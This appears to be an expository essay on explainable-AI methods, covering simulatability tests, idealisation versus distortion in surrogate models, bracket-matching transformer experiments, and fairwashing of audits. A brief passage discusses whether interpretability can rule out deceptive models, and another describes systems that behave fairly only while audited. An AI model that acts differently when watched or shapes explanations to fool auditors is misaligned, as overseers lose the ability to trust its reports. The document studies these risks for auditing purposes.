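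The classifier got half of the new texts wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Given only the task description and the class names, the simulator still scored above 70% on several datasets, so it was making many of the classifier's mistakes without having seen any of its decisions. Adding explanations changed few predictions, and their quality hardly seemed to matter. Two methods both scored 71.2% on the same group of occupations, although for "dentist" one showed words that count against the class, such as "scholarship" and "professor", and the other showed words that support it, such as "dentistry" and "teeth".

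An earlier remedy was to hide the class names behind labels such as "Class 0", so that simulators couldn't solve the task themselves. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different shortcut. They wrote an "explanation" that revealed only that Class 0 meant "surgeon", and it outscored every real explanation method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier decides.

All the simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so more capable ones may make better use of explanations. Three of the four showed small but consistent gains, clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues don't conclude that simulators ignore explanations completely. They recommend using difficult or unfamiliar tasks, testing more cases the classifier gets wrong, and including a baseline explanation that only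 leaks the labels.

Automated scores may also be a poor guide to how much explanations help human readers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On a larger version of the task, strong language models gained about 15 percentage points and weak ones about 30. These models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people answered, the language model agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

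Researchers still use automated scores in place of human ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) justifies this by citing an established correlation between simulatability and people's ratings of how useful explanations are. Hong and Roth's results suggest that this correlation should be checked again for each new task.

### From prediction to faithfulness

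If an explanation doesn't help a simulator, the explanation may be uninformative, or the simulator may have ignored it or already known the answer. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. Low scores also don't reliably identify false explanations, since those in *Pando* lowered an auditor's accuracy only slightly.

A large gain is harder to dismiss, because Gemini would have gained nothing by ignoring the rules from explanation training, so it must have used them. But the rules might have helped mainly by revealing that the model complies with almost everything short of serious crime. To check, one could tell Gemini only how often the model refuses borderline requests and see how much of the 0.81 remains. Hase and Potts found a small improvement of two points, but their test was more demanding. They made their varied questions harder to guess by choosing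 ones where the simulator and the model disagreed about the right answer.

People also bring outside knowledge to the task. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes that it is hard to ensure they predict from the explanation rather than from what they know about the world, and argues for measuring faithfulness separately.

Even a perfect gain would show only that explanations help predict outputs on related inputs, which is the second of the three standards of faithfulness. If the bank's network gave recent self-employment as its reason for refusing applicants, but its refusals really depended on missing payslips, the explanation could predict every test case and still be wrong about the reason. Hong and Roth therefore present their results as evidence that explanations can be useful, not that they are faithful accounts of how a model decides. To show faithfulness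 in that sense, researchers would need to change the quantity named in the explanation inside the network and see whether the decision changes accordingly.

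## When a simplified model distorts

Almost every simplified model misrepresents its network in some way, so an analyst has to decide which errors matter. Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in physics, biology and economics.

### Omission, idealisation and misleading error

A model can leave things out without stating anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a model that describes the planets' positions over time and disregards their other properties. An idealisation deliberately misrepresents its subject, for instance by treating ice as frictionless. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories", which makes any deliberate falsehood a distortion. A narrower definition is more useful for networks. A mismatch between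 the simplified model and the network is a distortion if it leads someone using the model to a false conclusion about the network.

Suppose a player hits a puck along a 60-metre rink at 5 metres per second, and the coefficient of friction is 0.03. A frictionless model predicts the puck will cover the first metre in 0.200 seconds. The real time is 0.201 seconds, so the idealisation hardly matters. But the same model predicts the puck will reach the far end after 12 seconds, whereas friction will stop it after about 42 metres.

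One justification for idealisations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Laymon, requires real systems to behave more like the ideal system as their conditions approach the ideal. The time a puck takes to slide its first metre meets this requirement. Whether the puck would ever stop on an endless rink does not, because even slight friction eventually stops it, but without friction it would slide forever. A slightly inaccurate model can therefore give a completely wrong answer to some questions.

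The bank example contains all three kinds of mismatch. The statement "The network refuses most people who have missed a payment" omits income but may well be true. The two-question rule has a sharp cutoff at three times the monthly repayments, although the network's score may rise gradually with income. This is an idealisation if the analyst knows about it and tells the reader. The rule also leaves out recent self-employment. Because it gives a decision for every applicant, it implies that self-employment makes no difference, which is a misleading error for anyone who wants to know how the network treats the self-employed.

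### Do idealised surrogates give understanding?

Critics object that a surrogate works differently from the network and sometimes gives different answers, so it offers a rationalisation and a false sense of understanding. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because successful scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that don't attract one another. The philosopher Catherine Elgin remarks that "there are no such molecules", but students still learn something about gases from the law.

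Some idealisations even ignore factors that matter. Fleisher takes an example from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, in which a game theory model explains how vampire bats could have evolved to feed others that have failed to find a meal. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

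Fleisher lists three signs that a falsehood is an idealisation and not just a mistake:

- It makes the model simple enough to understand.
- It marks some factors as unimportant, often by setting their influence to an obviously false value such as zero.
- It directs attention to the causal pattern the user cares about.

Fleisher argues that LIME has all three. For a loan applicant, LIME tests small changes to the application, so it might show that slightly more income would help while leaving out the effect of a huge change in existing debts. That suits an applicant who can make only small changes.

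These signs are evidence but not proof, as Fleisher acknowledges. The second is especially weak for networks. A physicist knows that molecules attract one another and when this can be ignored. A loan applicant who sees a weight of zero for employment history in the simplified model has no such knowledge, and may conclude that the network doesn't use employment history.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, shares the starting point but is less optimistic about current methods. A simplification went wrong in a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which saved computation by treating nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore overstated the farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption was later dropped. The gas law is also false but succeeds as an idealisation, so falsehood alone can't explain why the Dutch one failed.

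According to Sullivan, a surrogate's success depends on its purpose. If it is meant to show what made the difference to a decision, it may misrepresent only factors that made no difference. Sullivan describes two checks. The first compares the surrogate's outputs with the network's on every input. The second removes the features the surrogate treats as irrelevant and tests whether the network's decision stays the same. If recent self-employment caused the 40 refusals, the two-question rule fails the second check, because removing that information would turn those refusals into approvals.

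Sullivan found that LIME and similar methods probably fail such checks, and knew of no experiment that carried out the second check in full. Ablation tests on circuits are similar, but they remove parts of the network instead of features of the input.

A surrogate that works for one purpose may fail for another. Suppose an applicant falls just short on income and asks how to get the loan. Based on the rule, the answer is to earn more, but if the applicant does so by becoming a freelancer, the network will still reject the application. Sullivan points out that advice on reversing a decision has to reflect how features depend on one another in the real world, while an explanation of the network's decision can sometimes ignore those dependencies.

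### A test based on questions and inputs

Many philosophers consider an idealisation harmless if replacing it with the truth would barely change the model's predictions, as *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice (2019) objects that this assumes we can separate a model's accurate parts from its inaccurate ones. A linear surrogate for a network, for example, has no single false assumption to replace, because its whole calculation differs from the network's.

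We can avoid this problem by judging the conclusions people draw from a model instead of its parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations as surrogates for answering causal questions about a system. It defines an interpretability task by a distribution of questions, a set of permitted explanations and a measure of error. We can't say definitively how wrong an explanation is until someone has chosen all three.

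Together, these accounts support a working test. *For a given question and range of inputs, a mismatch distorts if the simplified model gives a materially wrong answer to that question about the network somewhere in that range.* How large an error must be to count as material depends on what the user will do with the answer.

Suppose 50 of the bank's 1,000 applicants had recently become self-employed. The rule would approve 40 of them and the network approved none. The other 950 applicants account for the remaining 20 disagreements. Two people now use the rule to learn about the network:

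| Question | Answer from the rule | Answer from the network |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all applicants does it approve? | 52% | 50% |
| What share of the recently self-employed does it approve? | 80% | 0% |

The first answer is close enough for a manager who wants a rough estimate of next year's lending, but the second would seriously mislead an auditor. The rule, the network and the 60 disagreements are the same in both cases, so whether the rule distorts depends on the question it is used to answer.

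Scientists can also test an idealisation by comparing it with something more realistic, a practice known as de-idealisation. Luo and Chua (2026) distinguish comparisons within a model, between models and with measurements. Researchers who study networks have an advantage because they can usually run the network itself on any input they can write down, but choosing the inputs is difficult.

### Brackets the network had never seen

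An early test of simplified transformers on new kinds of input comes from Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, such as `([])[]`, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The hard part is to close each bracket with the right type, so the researchers scored only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their partners. They used three main kinds of test string:

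- *Familiar structures* had the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as a training string, but with different types of bracket.
- *New structures* had patterns that never appeared in training.
- *Deeper strings* had brackets nested up to 20 deep.

The networks were perfect on familiar structures, almost perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on more deeply nested strings. They had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer seemed to calculate the nesting depth at each position, and the second used that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

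Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention step in the second layer in three ways:

1. *Dimension reduction.* They found the directions in which the query and key vectors varied most across 1,000 training strings, and kept only the first few of the 32.
2. *Clustering.* They sorted the vectors from the same strings into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of its group.
3. *One-hot attention.* They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. This required no data.

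Each method produced a replacement model that the researchers could run on any string and compare with the original network.

A replacement model reduced to four dimensions matched the network's predictions on nearly 100% of familiar structures. On new structures its predictions differed considerably from the network's, though the network still got almost everything right. Simplifying by clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who studied only these simplified versions would have underestimated the network. An eight-dimensional version also did badly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the network handled correctly.

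One-hot attention erred in the other direction, overstating the network's accuracy on deeper strings. It matched the network closely on familiar and new structures, but was slightly more accurate than the network on deeper strings.

Friedman and colleagues could partly explain both errors. Matching brackets always have an even number of positions between them, and the vectors strongly encoded whether the depth was odd or even. The simplified vectors kept this signal but blurred finer differences between depths, so the replacement models often attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. This mattered less on familiar strings. On deeper strings, the original network sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still gave too much to others. One-hot attention removed this mistake by putting all the attention on the position that had received the most.

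### Computer code and commands

The researchers next trained larger networks, with four layers of four heads, to predict the next character in Java functions. They reduced the dimensions of one head at a time and compared the simplified network's predictions with the original's wherever the original was right. Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, languages the networks had not seen in training.

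The gap was larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. One head seemed to help copy earlier words by the same mechanism that continues "Aunt" with "Sally". When the researchers reduced this head from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

There was no clear gap on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training. Friedman and colleagues suggest that human-written code contains other clues to the correct bracket, so precise attention matters less. In another experiment, networks translated commands such as "turn thrice" into actions. New combinations with the verb "jump" showed no visible gap, but longer sequences showed a small, consistent one.

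These results show that a simplified model can match a network on familiar inputs but misrepresent it on others. They don't show how often this happens in large language models, because all the networks were small. The code and command experiments also simplified only one head at a time, and simplifying a whole circuit might make the gaps larger. In a related case, pruned circuits chose pronouns by a different rule than the full network did.

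Fitting the simplification to more varied inputs might also narrow the gaps. But dimension reduction keeps the directions with the most variation, so it may drop a feature that varies little but is essential on unusual inputs.

### Later tests

More recent work supports the main finding and explores possible remedies. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a small network, then gradually changed the network's inputs. As the inputs shifted, the unchanged autoencoder became less faithful, while a version that adapted to the shift stayed almost as faithful as before. This remedy helps only if someone notices the shift and can adapt the explanation to it.

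*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 networks to judge bracket strings and used their internal activity on familiar inputs to predict their behaviour on unfamiliar ones. The networks fell into groups that followed different systematic rules. Certain attention patterns were associated with the rule based on nesting, although some of the attention heads involved suppressed that rule. Observing a network's internals can therefore help predict its behaviour without showing what causes it.

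*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends routinely testing interpretations on new kinds of input. Ideally, these inputs would preserve the supposed mechanism but break any shortcut that could produce the same answers.

### Can a narrower claim solve the problem?

Another way to avoid distortion is to state which conditions the simplified model covers. Neuroscientists did this when they simplified detailed computer simulations, with thousands of parameters, of neurons in a rat's cortex. They considered only how a neuron responds when something touches a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat. A short calculation could then predict with 97% accuracy whether the neuron would fire. It counts the active inputs, weights them by location and timing, and subtracts a penalty if the neuron has just fired. The same kind of calculation worked for seven simulated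 neurons with different shapes. It doesn't cover a rat that is actively moving its whiskers, which requires additional features.

The bank's analyst could similarly limit the claim to applicants who haven't recently become self-employed, and report that the rule matches the network on 98% of them. This is more informative than reporting a 94% match across all applicants, because the reader learns where not to use the rule.

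For this to work, users must be able to tell whether a new case falls within the range. Physicists know that the ideal gas law works best at low pressure and high temperature. The limits of a simplified model of a network are rarely understood this well. In the Java experiment, deeper nesting made no clear difference but a new programming language did, which would have been hard to predict.

A more serious objection is that the cases outside the range may be the ones that matter most. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that no single simplified explanation can stay faithful under every distribution of inputs. If P is the original distribution and A is a rare group on which the explanation is wrong, the proof considers a new distribution

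P̃ = (1 − λ)P + λP(· | A),

which takes a share λ of its cases from A alone. For the bank, let A be the recently self-employed, where the rule is wrong 80% of the time. If λ is 0.2, perhaps because a new branch attracts freelancers, the overall error rises from 6% to 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 80% = 20.8%. Neither the rule nor the network has changed.

Ordinary testing can easily miss such groups. If a simplified model and a network disagree on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no disagreements. Simplification may also do the most damage on unusual cases. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier work in which pruning image networks mainly hurt their performance on certain images, which people also tended to find harder to classify.

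Barez and colleagues ask whether researchers who find no "deception circuits" in a simplified copy of a model can conclude that the model itself is safe. Under the working test, the copy has to be faithful in the rare situations where the model might deceive someone, so matching the model on ordinary text isn't enough.

Researchers could study a network only in situations where deception would benefit it. A narrow claim about these dangerous cases would be more useful than a broad one about ordinary conversation. But researchers would first have to think of the cases and create realistic examples, and the claim would not cover any they missed.

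### Non-compliance is not distortion

When the two-question rule is imposed on the network, the rule is the bank's policy, and the 60 disagreements are cases where the network fails to follow it. The rule doesn't misdescribe the network, because it states only what the network should do. Similarly, a credit network that gave someone a lower risk score for having more debt would break the requirement that Tan studied, but this wouldn't make the requirement a distorted description of the network.

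This changes as soon as someone presents the rule as a description. Suppose the bank publishes the two questions on its website under the heading "How we decide". A freelancer who meets both conditions might turn down an offer from another lender, expecting approval, and then be refused. The 40 refusals are now evidence of distortion as well as non-compliance. (If the bank published the rule in order to hide those refusals, it would also be guilty of manipulation.)

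The two problems can have different fixes. Retraining the network to follow the rule would solve both. Adding a sentence about self-employment to the website would end the distortion, but the network would still break the bank's policy unless the bank also changed the policy.

A network can also comply perfectly with a model that is wrong about the world. Sullivan separates how a surrogate represents a network from how a network represents the world. If a network exactly followed the blood sugar simulator with its feedback loops removed, the simulator would describe that network accurately, but both would be wrong about patients whose bodies have those loops.

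## When the agreement is manipulated

"Manipulation" has two unrelated meanings in this field. Manipulating a variable means intervening on it, as when an auditor raises an applicant's income and reruns the network. Manipulation can also be an accusation that someone chose the simplified model, or altered the network, to pass the test while giving a false impression. For example, a bank might show the auditor a rule it picked because the rule hides refusals.

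The mismatch between the rule and the network may be the same as in an innocent error. Many simplified models fit a network about equally well, so the bank can choose among them.

### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define the practice as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". They imagine a company that has to explain its decisions to a group of people who have complained. The company builds a surrogate for its complex model. Besides the surrogate's output agreement with the model, the researchers measure the unfairness of both:

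unfairness = |approval rate in one group − approval rate in the other|

Fairwashing succeeds if the surrogate agrees closely with the model but is much less unfair. The unfairness measure, demographic parity, compares only how often each group gets a positive decision, not whether the right people get one.

The researchers wrote a search program, LaundryML, to show that this is possible. Its surrogates are rule lists, in which the first rule that applies to a person gives the answer. The program works as follows:

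1. Label each person with the complex model's decision.
2. Find the rule list with the lowest value of (1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.
3. Forbid one of the conditions in that list and search again, until there are 50 rule lists.
4. Let the company choose among them.

With β = 0, this is ordinary extraction. Suppose one list disagrees with the model on 5% of people and has an unfairness of 0.20, while another of the same length disagrees on 9% and has an unfairness of 0.05. At β = 0.1 they score 0.065 and 0.086 before the penalty for length, so the list that agrees more with the model is chosen. At β = 0.5 they score 0.125 and 0.070, so the fairer-looking list is chosen.

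Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. From each set of results they took the rule list with the highest agreement among those at most half as unfair as the model:

| Prediction | Groups compared | Model's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (US census) | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
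| Reoffending within two years (Florida) | Racial groups | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The income result is more worrying, because the other surrogate gives the wrong answer for a quarter of people and would probably not convince an auditor. A tool that ranks features by their influence put gender second in the income model and last in its surrogate.

Single decisions were even easier to explain this way. The researchers looked at 2,634 women the income model had rejected. In each case, the model had also treated the woman's closest matches in the data unequally. For every woman, the program found a rule list that matched the model's decision about her and showed no unfairness among those matches.

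### How widely it works

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with four datasets, four kinds of complex model (including neural networks) and four measures of unfairness. It looked for logistic regressions less than half as unfair as the model. These surrogates agreed with the model on more than 92% of people in the income data, 96% in a bank's marketing data, 90% in data on credit card defaults and 81% in the reoffending data. Making the surrogates look fairer reduced agreement only slightly. However, the unfairness of the credit card models was at most 0.04 to begin with, so there was little to conceal.

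Surrogates tailored to the people who complained did about as well on people the company had not used to build them, so an auditor could not count on them failing for everyone else. Many also matched models other than the one they were built to imitate. One surrogate for a neural network agreed with it on 95% of people in the income data, and with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. A company could therefore keep using the same flattering explanation after updating its system.

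The researchers suggest measuring the risk of fairwashing by finding the least unfair surrogate among those above a required level of agreement with the model. If even that surrogate is nearly as unfair as the model, fairwashing can't work. By this measure, the risk was higher for the income data than for the reoffending data.

### Picking one true explanation out of many

A true explanation can still be cherry-picked. This can happen with counterfactual explanations, which tell people what changes would have led to a different decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application Bob's model refuses. Bob truthfully tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it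 by identifying as male and changing nothing else, even though he had said that he prefers explanations with the fewest changes.

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the provider's models and methods can produce another one that ranks higher by the provider's criterion.

The trouble is that a provider can look at the results and then announce a different criterion. In another of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 could get a loan in either of these ways:

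- earn €28,000 and be a man;
- earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be 31.

The explanation that mentions gender scores better by number of changes, while the other explanation scores slightly better on a standard measure of distance. Both criteria are respectable, so an auditor who sees only the announced criterion has no reason to object.

Even an auditor with all the code may need to check many cases to detect manipulation. In one test, the provider claimed to minimise the number of changes in its explanations but secretly avoided those that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten explanations all fitted the claim, but eight of the first 100 did not.

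Quality scores were little help in detecting manipulation when the random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) weren't fixed. Hinns and colleagues ran the same method 100 times with all features and 100 times without the sensitive ones. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted version needed fewer changes on average, so it scored better on the announced criterion. They conclude that providers should have to fix the model, method, criterion and seeds in advance, preferably under an industry-wide standard. An auditor who reproduces an explanation exactly still can't tell how many others the provider tried and left out.

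### What a 94% average can hide

The two-question rule disagrees with the bank's network on 60 of 1,000 applications. Suppose that 900 of the applicants belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority, and that 50 of the disagreements concern the minority:

| | Majority (900) | Minority (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 10 | 50 |
| Agreement | 98.9% | 50% |
| Network approves | 470 (52%) | 30 (30%) |
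| Rule approves | 470 (52%) | 50 (50%) |
| Rule's approvals among those the network approves | 465 of 470 | 15 of 30 |
| Rule's approvals among those the network refuses | 5 of 430 | 35 of 70 |

Among the minority, the rule approves half of the people the network approves and half of those it refuses, so its decisions carry no information about the network's. Overall agreement is still 94%, and the rule shows a 2-point gap in approval rates where the network has a 22-point gap.

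*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves how a rule's errors are related to the unfairness it hides. An error counts as +1 when the rule approves someone the network refuses and −1 when it refuses someone the network approves, while agreement counts as 0. The rule's approval rate in a group is then the network's rate plus the group's average error. Here the average error is (35 − 15)/100 = 0.20 for the minority and 0 for the majority, so the rule hides 20 percentage points of the gap between their approval rates.

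Low agreement in one group is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself show that the rule hides a gap. If the rule's 50 errors on the minority had been 25 wrong approvals and 25 wrong denials, agreement would still be 50%, but the rule would show the correct approval rate for the group. It would be useless to any individual applicant, but it wouldn't make the bank look fairer.

### Detecting it, and why a detector can't be conclusive

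Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues turned this comparison into a detector in *Washing The Unwashable*. The detector uses KL divergence to measure how far apart the two groups are on the figures in the last two rows of the table and the matching shares of refusals. A score above a chosen threshold counts as fairwashing. The auditor needs the complainants' data, the decisions they received and access to the surrogate, but doesn't need access to the complex model. In one test on the reoffending data, halving the unfairness of a surrogate tree quadrupled its score.

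The same researchers prove that an honest surrogate can also make an unfair model look fairer. Suppose a rule approves 95% of the people the network approves and 5% of those it refuses, in both groups alike. If the network approves a share p of a group, the rule approves

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p.

Any difference between the groups therefore shrinks to nine-tenths of its true size, and the 22-point gap becomes 20 points. Imperfect agreement causes this shrinkage without anyone intending it, so the threshold has to allow for it.

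Surrogates can fit some groups much worse than others even when nobody has manipulated them. Balagopalan and colleagues tested several ordinary methods. On a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, LIME's agreement with the network was 21 percentage points below average for the racial group it fit worst, and a small decision tree's was about 12 points below. The group with the worst fit was not always the minority. Retraining the surrogates to treat groups more equally helped only in some cases.

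Small groups also make the figures noisy. Even if a rule matches the network 94% of the time in every group, it has a 12% chance of disagreeing with the network on at least two of ten minority applicants, which would put the measured agreement at 80% or less.

No choice of threshold removes these problems. On the reoffending data, one complex model had an unfairness of 0.214, but with a loose threshold, a surrogate could appear completely fair and still pass. With the threshold halved, the fairest-looking surrogate to pass had an unfairness of 0.107. A stricter threshold limits what a dishonest company can hide but also leads to more false accusations against honest companies.

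Other detectors look for different kinds of manipulation. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes AXE, a method that caught every case of fairwashing in its tests. In those cases, someone had swapped in a model that made identical predictions but misled tools for ranking features. The result is strong for this kind of deception, but it doesn't establish who chose a surrogate or why.

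An auditor who can see the network's decisions and the applicants' groups can find unfairness more simply, by comparing the approval rates of 52% and 30% without any surrogate. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, recommend testing decisions directly for this reason. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a refused applicant contesting a bank's decision. In an adversarial setting, the bank has no incentive to give a revealing explanation and can choose among many plausible ones.

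### Two firms, one rule

Suppose two lenders use the same network and each publishes the two-question rule as a description of how it decides. Their analysts compared the same set of rules, but the first kept the one that fitted best and the second kept the one that made approval rates look most equal, which happened to be the same rule. Minority applicants who read it are misled equally in both cases, but it seems wrong to accuse both lenders of the same thing.

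Manipulation could be defined by intent, which fits ordinary language and explains why the second lender seems worse, but an auditor can't observe intent, and both lenders had the same incentive to look fair. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) compares selecting flattering results to p-hacking, where researchers try many analyses and report the ones that give a significant result. It notes that choices made after seeing the data can bias a result even when nobody wants to mislead.

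Another answer is that it lies in the selection procedure. The second lender's search would have favoured a fair-looking rule whether the network was fair or not, so the small gap in its rule is poor evidence of fairness. The first lender searched without considering the gap, so its rule was some evidence of fairness, although misleading in this case.

Sharma and colleagues show that an explanation proves little when the search for the model behind it is unrestricted. They looked for models at least as accurate as a standard model, but in which that model's most important feature fell outside the top three. A directed search found one within an hour for 15 of 23 datasets, and in under six minutes for 14 of those. A feature is easy to demote if it shares information with others, but not if it is independent of all the rest. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a score for how much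 the most important features can vary among near-optimal models. It is 0 if some feature is among the most important in all of them, and 1 if no feature consistently is.

The objection to judging by procedure is that the published rule doesn't show which procedure produced it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer run many reasonable analyses and see whether the reported explanation is an outlier. This test would clear both lenders, since an honest search produces the same rule. A lender could also mislead its applicants without cherry-picking, as Hinns and colleagues define it, by announcing in advance that it prefers rules with equal approval rates and then following that procedure exactly.

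Judging manipulation by its effect avoids these difficulties, because an auditor can measure the hidden 20 points without knowing anyone's motives or methods. It also protects applicants, who don't care why the rule is misleading. But it counts the first lender's honest mistake as manipulation, which removes the distinction between manipulation and distortion.

The most workable definition considers both effect and procedure. *An agreement is manipulated if it gives a false impression and the selection process favoured that impression.* By this test, the first lender's rule only distorts, while the second lender's is manipulated. Intent affects how much blame someone deserves. A careless analyst can publish a manipulated result without lying if their software happened to favour flattering rules.

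This also means that the first lender can become blameworthy. If an auditor shows it the figures for the minority and it keeps publishing the rule without comment, it does so knowing what the rule hides. Until then, the second lender is more to blame, but both owe their applicants a correction.

### Repair or deception?

A company can also make the agreement look better by changing the network. Suppose the auditor reports the 60 disagreements and the bank responds by retraining its network to follow the two questions it has published. The auditor should want the bank's decisions to match its stated policy, so this retraining is welcome, even if it may look like tampering with the evidence, provided that the match also holds for inputs outside the audit and the bank discloses the change.

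If the bank retrains only on the audited files, the network may just memorise them. In the worst case, a system gives fair answers only while someone is auditing it, which Sharma and colleagues compare to carmakers cheating on emissions tests. The auditor should therefore use fresh applications that the bank hasn't seen, include enough from the minority to measure agreement for that group separately, and compare the results with the decisions real customers receive. Fresh applications are more useful here than against a fairwashed surrogate, which can still hide the same gap among new applicants. If the network itself follows the rule for new applicants in both groups, it is treating them as the bank promised.

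Disclosure matters because last year the network refused 35 minority applicants who met both published conditions. If the bank retrains the network without saying so, its description becomes true from then on, but those applicants still believe that the bank judged them by the two conditions, and they have no reason to ask for a new decision. The bank should say when it changed the network, what it changed and whose applications the old version affected. If the retrained network still doesn't follow the description on new applicants, an honest announcement won't fix that, but it will let them know not to rely on the description.

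Searching for a fairer model can be legitimate. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) recommends it when several models are about equally accurate, because choosing on accuracy alone gives a much less fair result. Mathematically, this can be the same search that produces a fairwashed surrogate. Aïvodji and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that building such a surrogate amounts to training a model under a fairness constraint, with the complex model's decisions as the correct answers.

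The two-question rule changes who gets a loan only if the bank uses it to make decisions. If the bank replaced its network with the rule, 35 minority applicants whom the network refuses would get loans and 15 whom it approves would not, so the group's actual approval rate would rise from 30% to 50%. If the bank keeps the network and only publishes the rule, the reported rate also rises to 50%, but every applicant gets the same decision as before.
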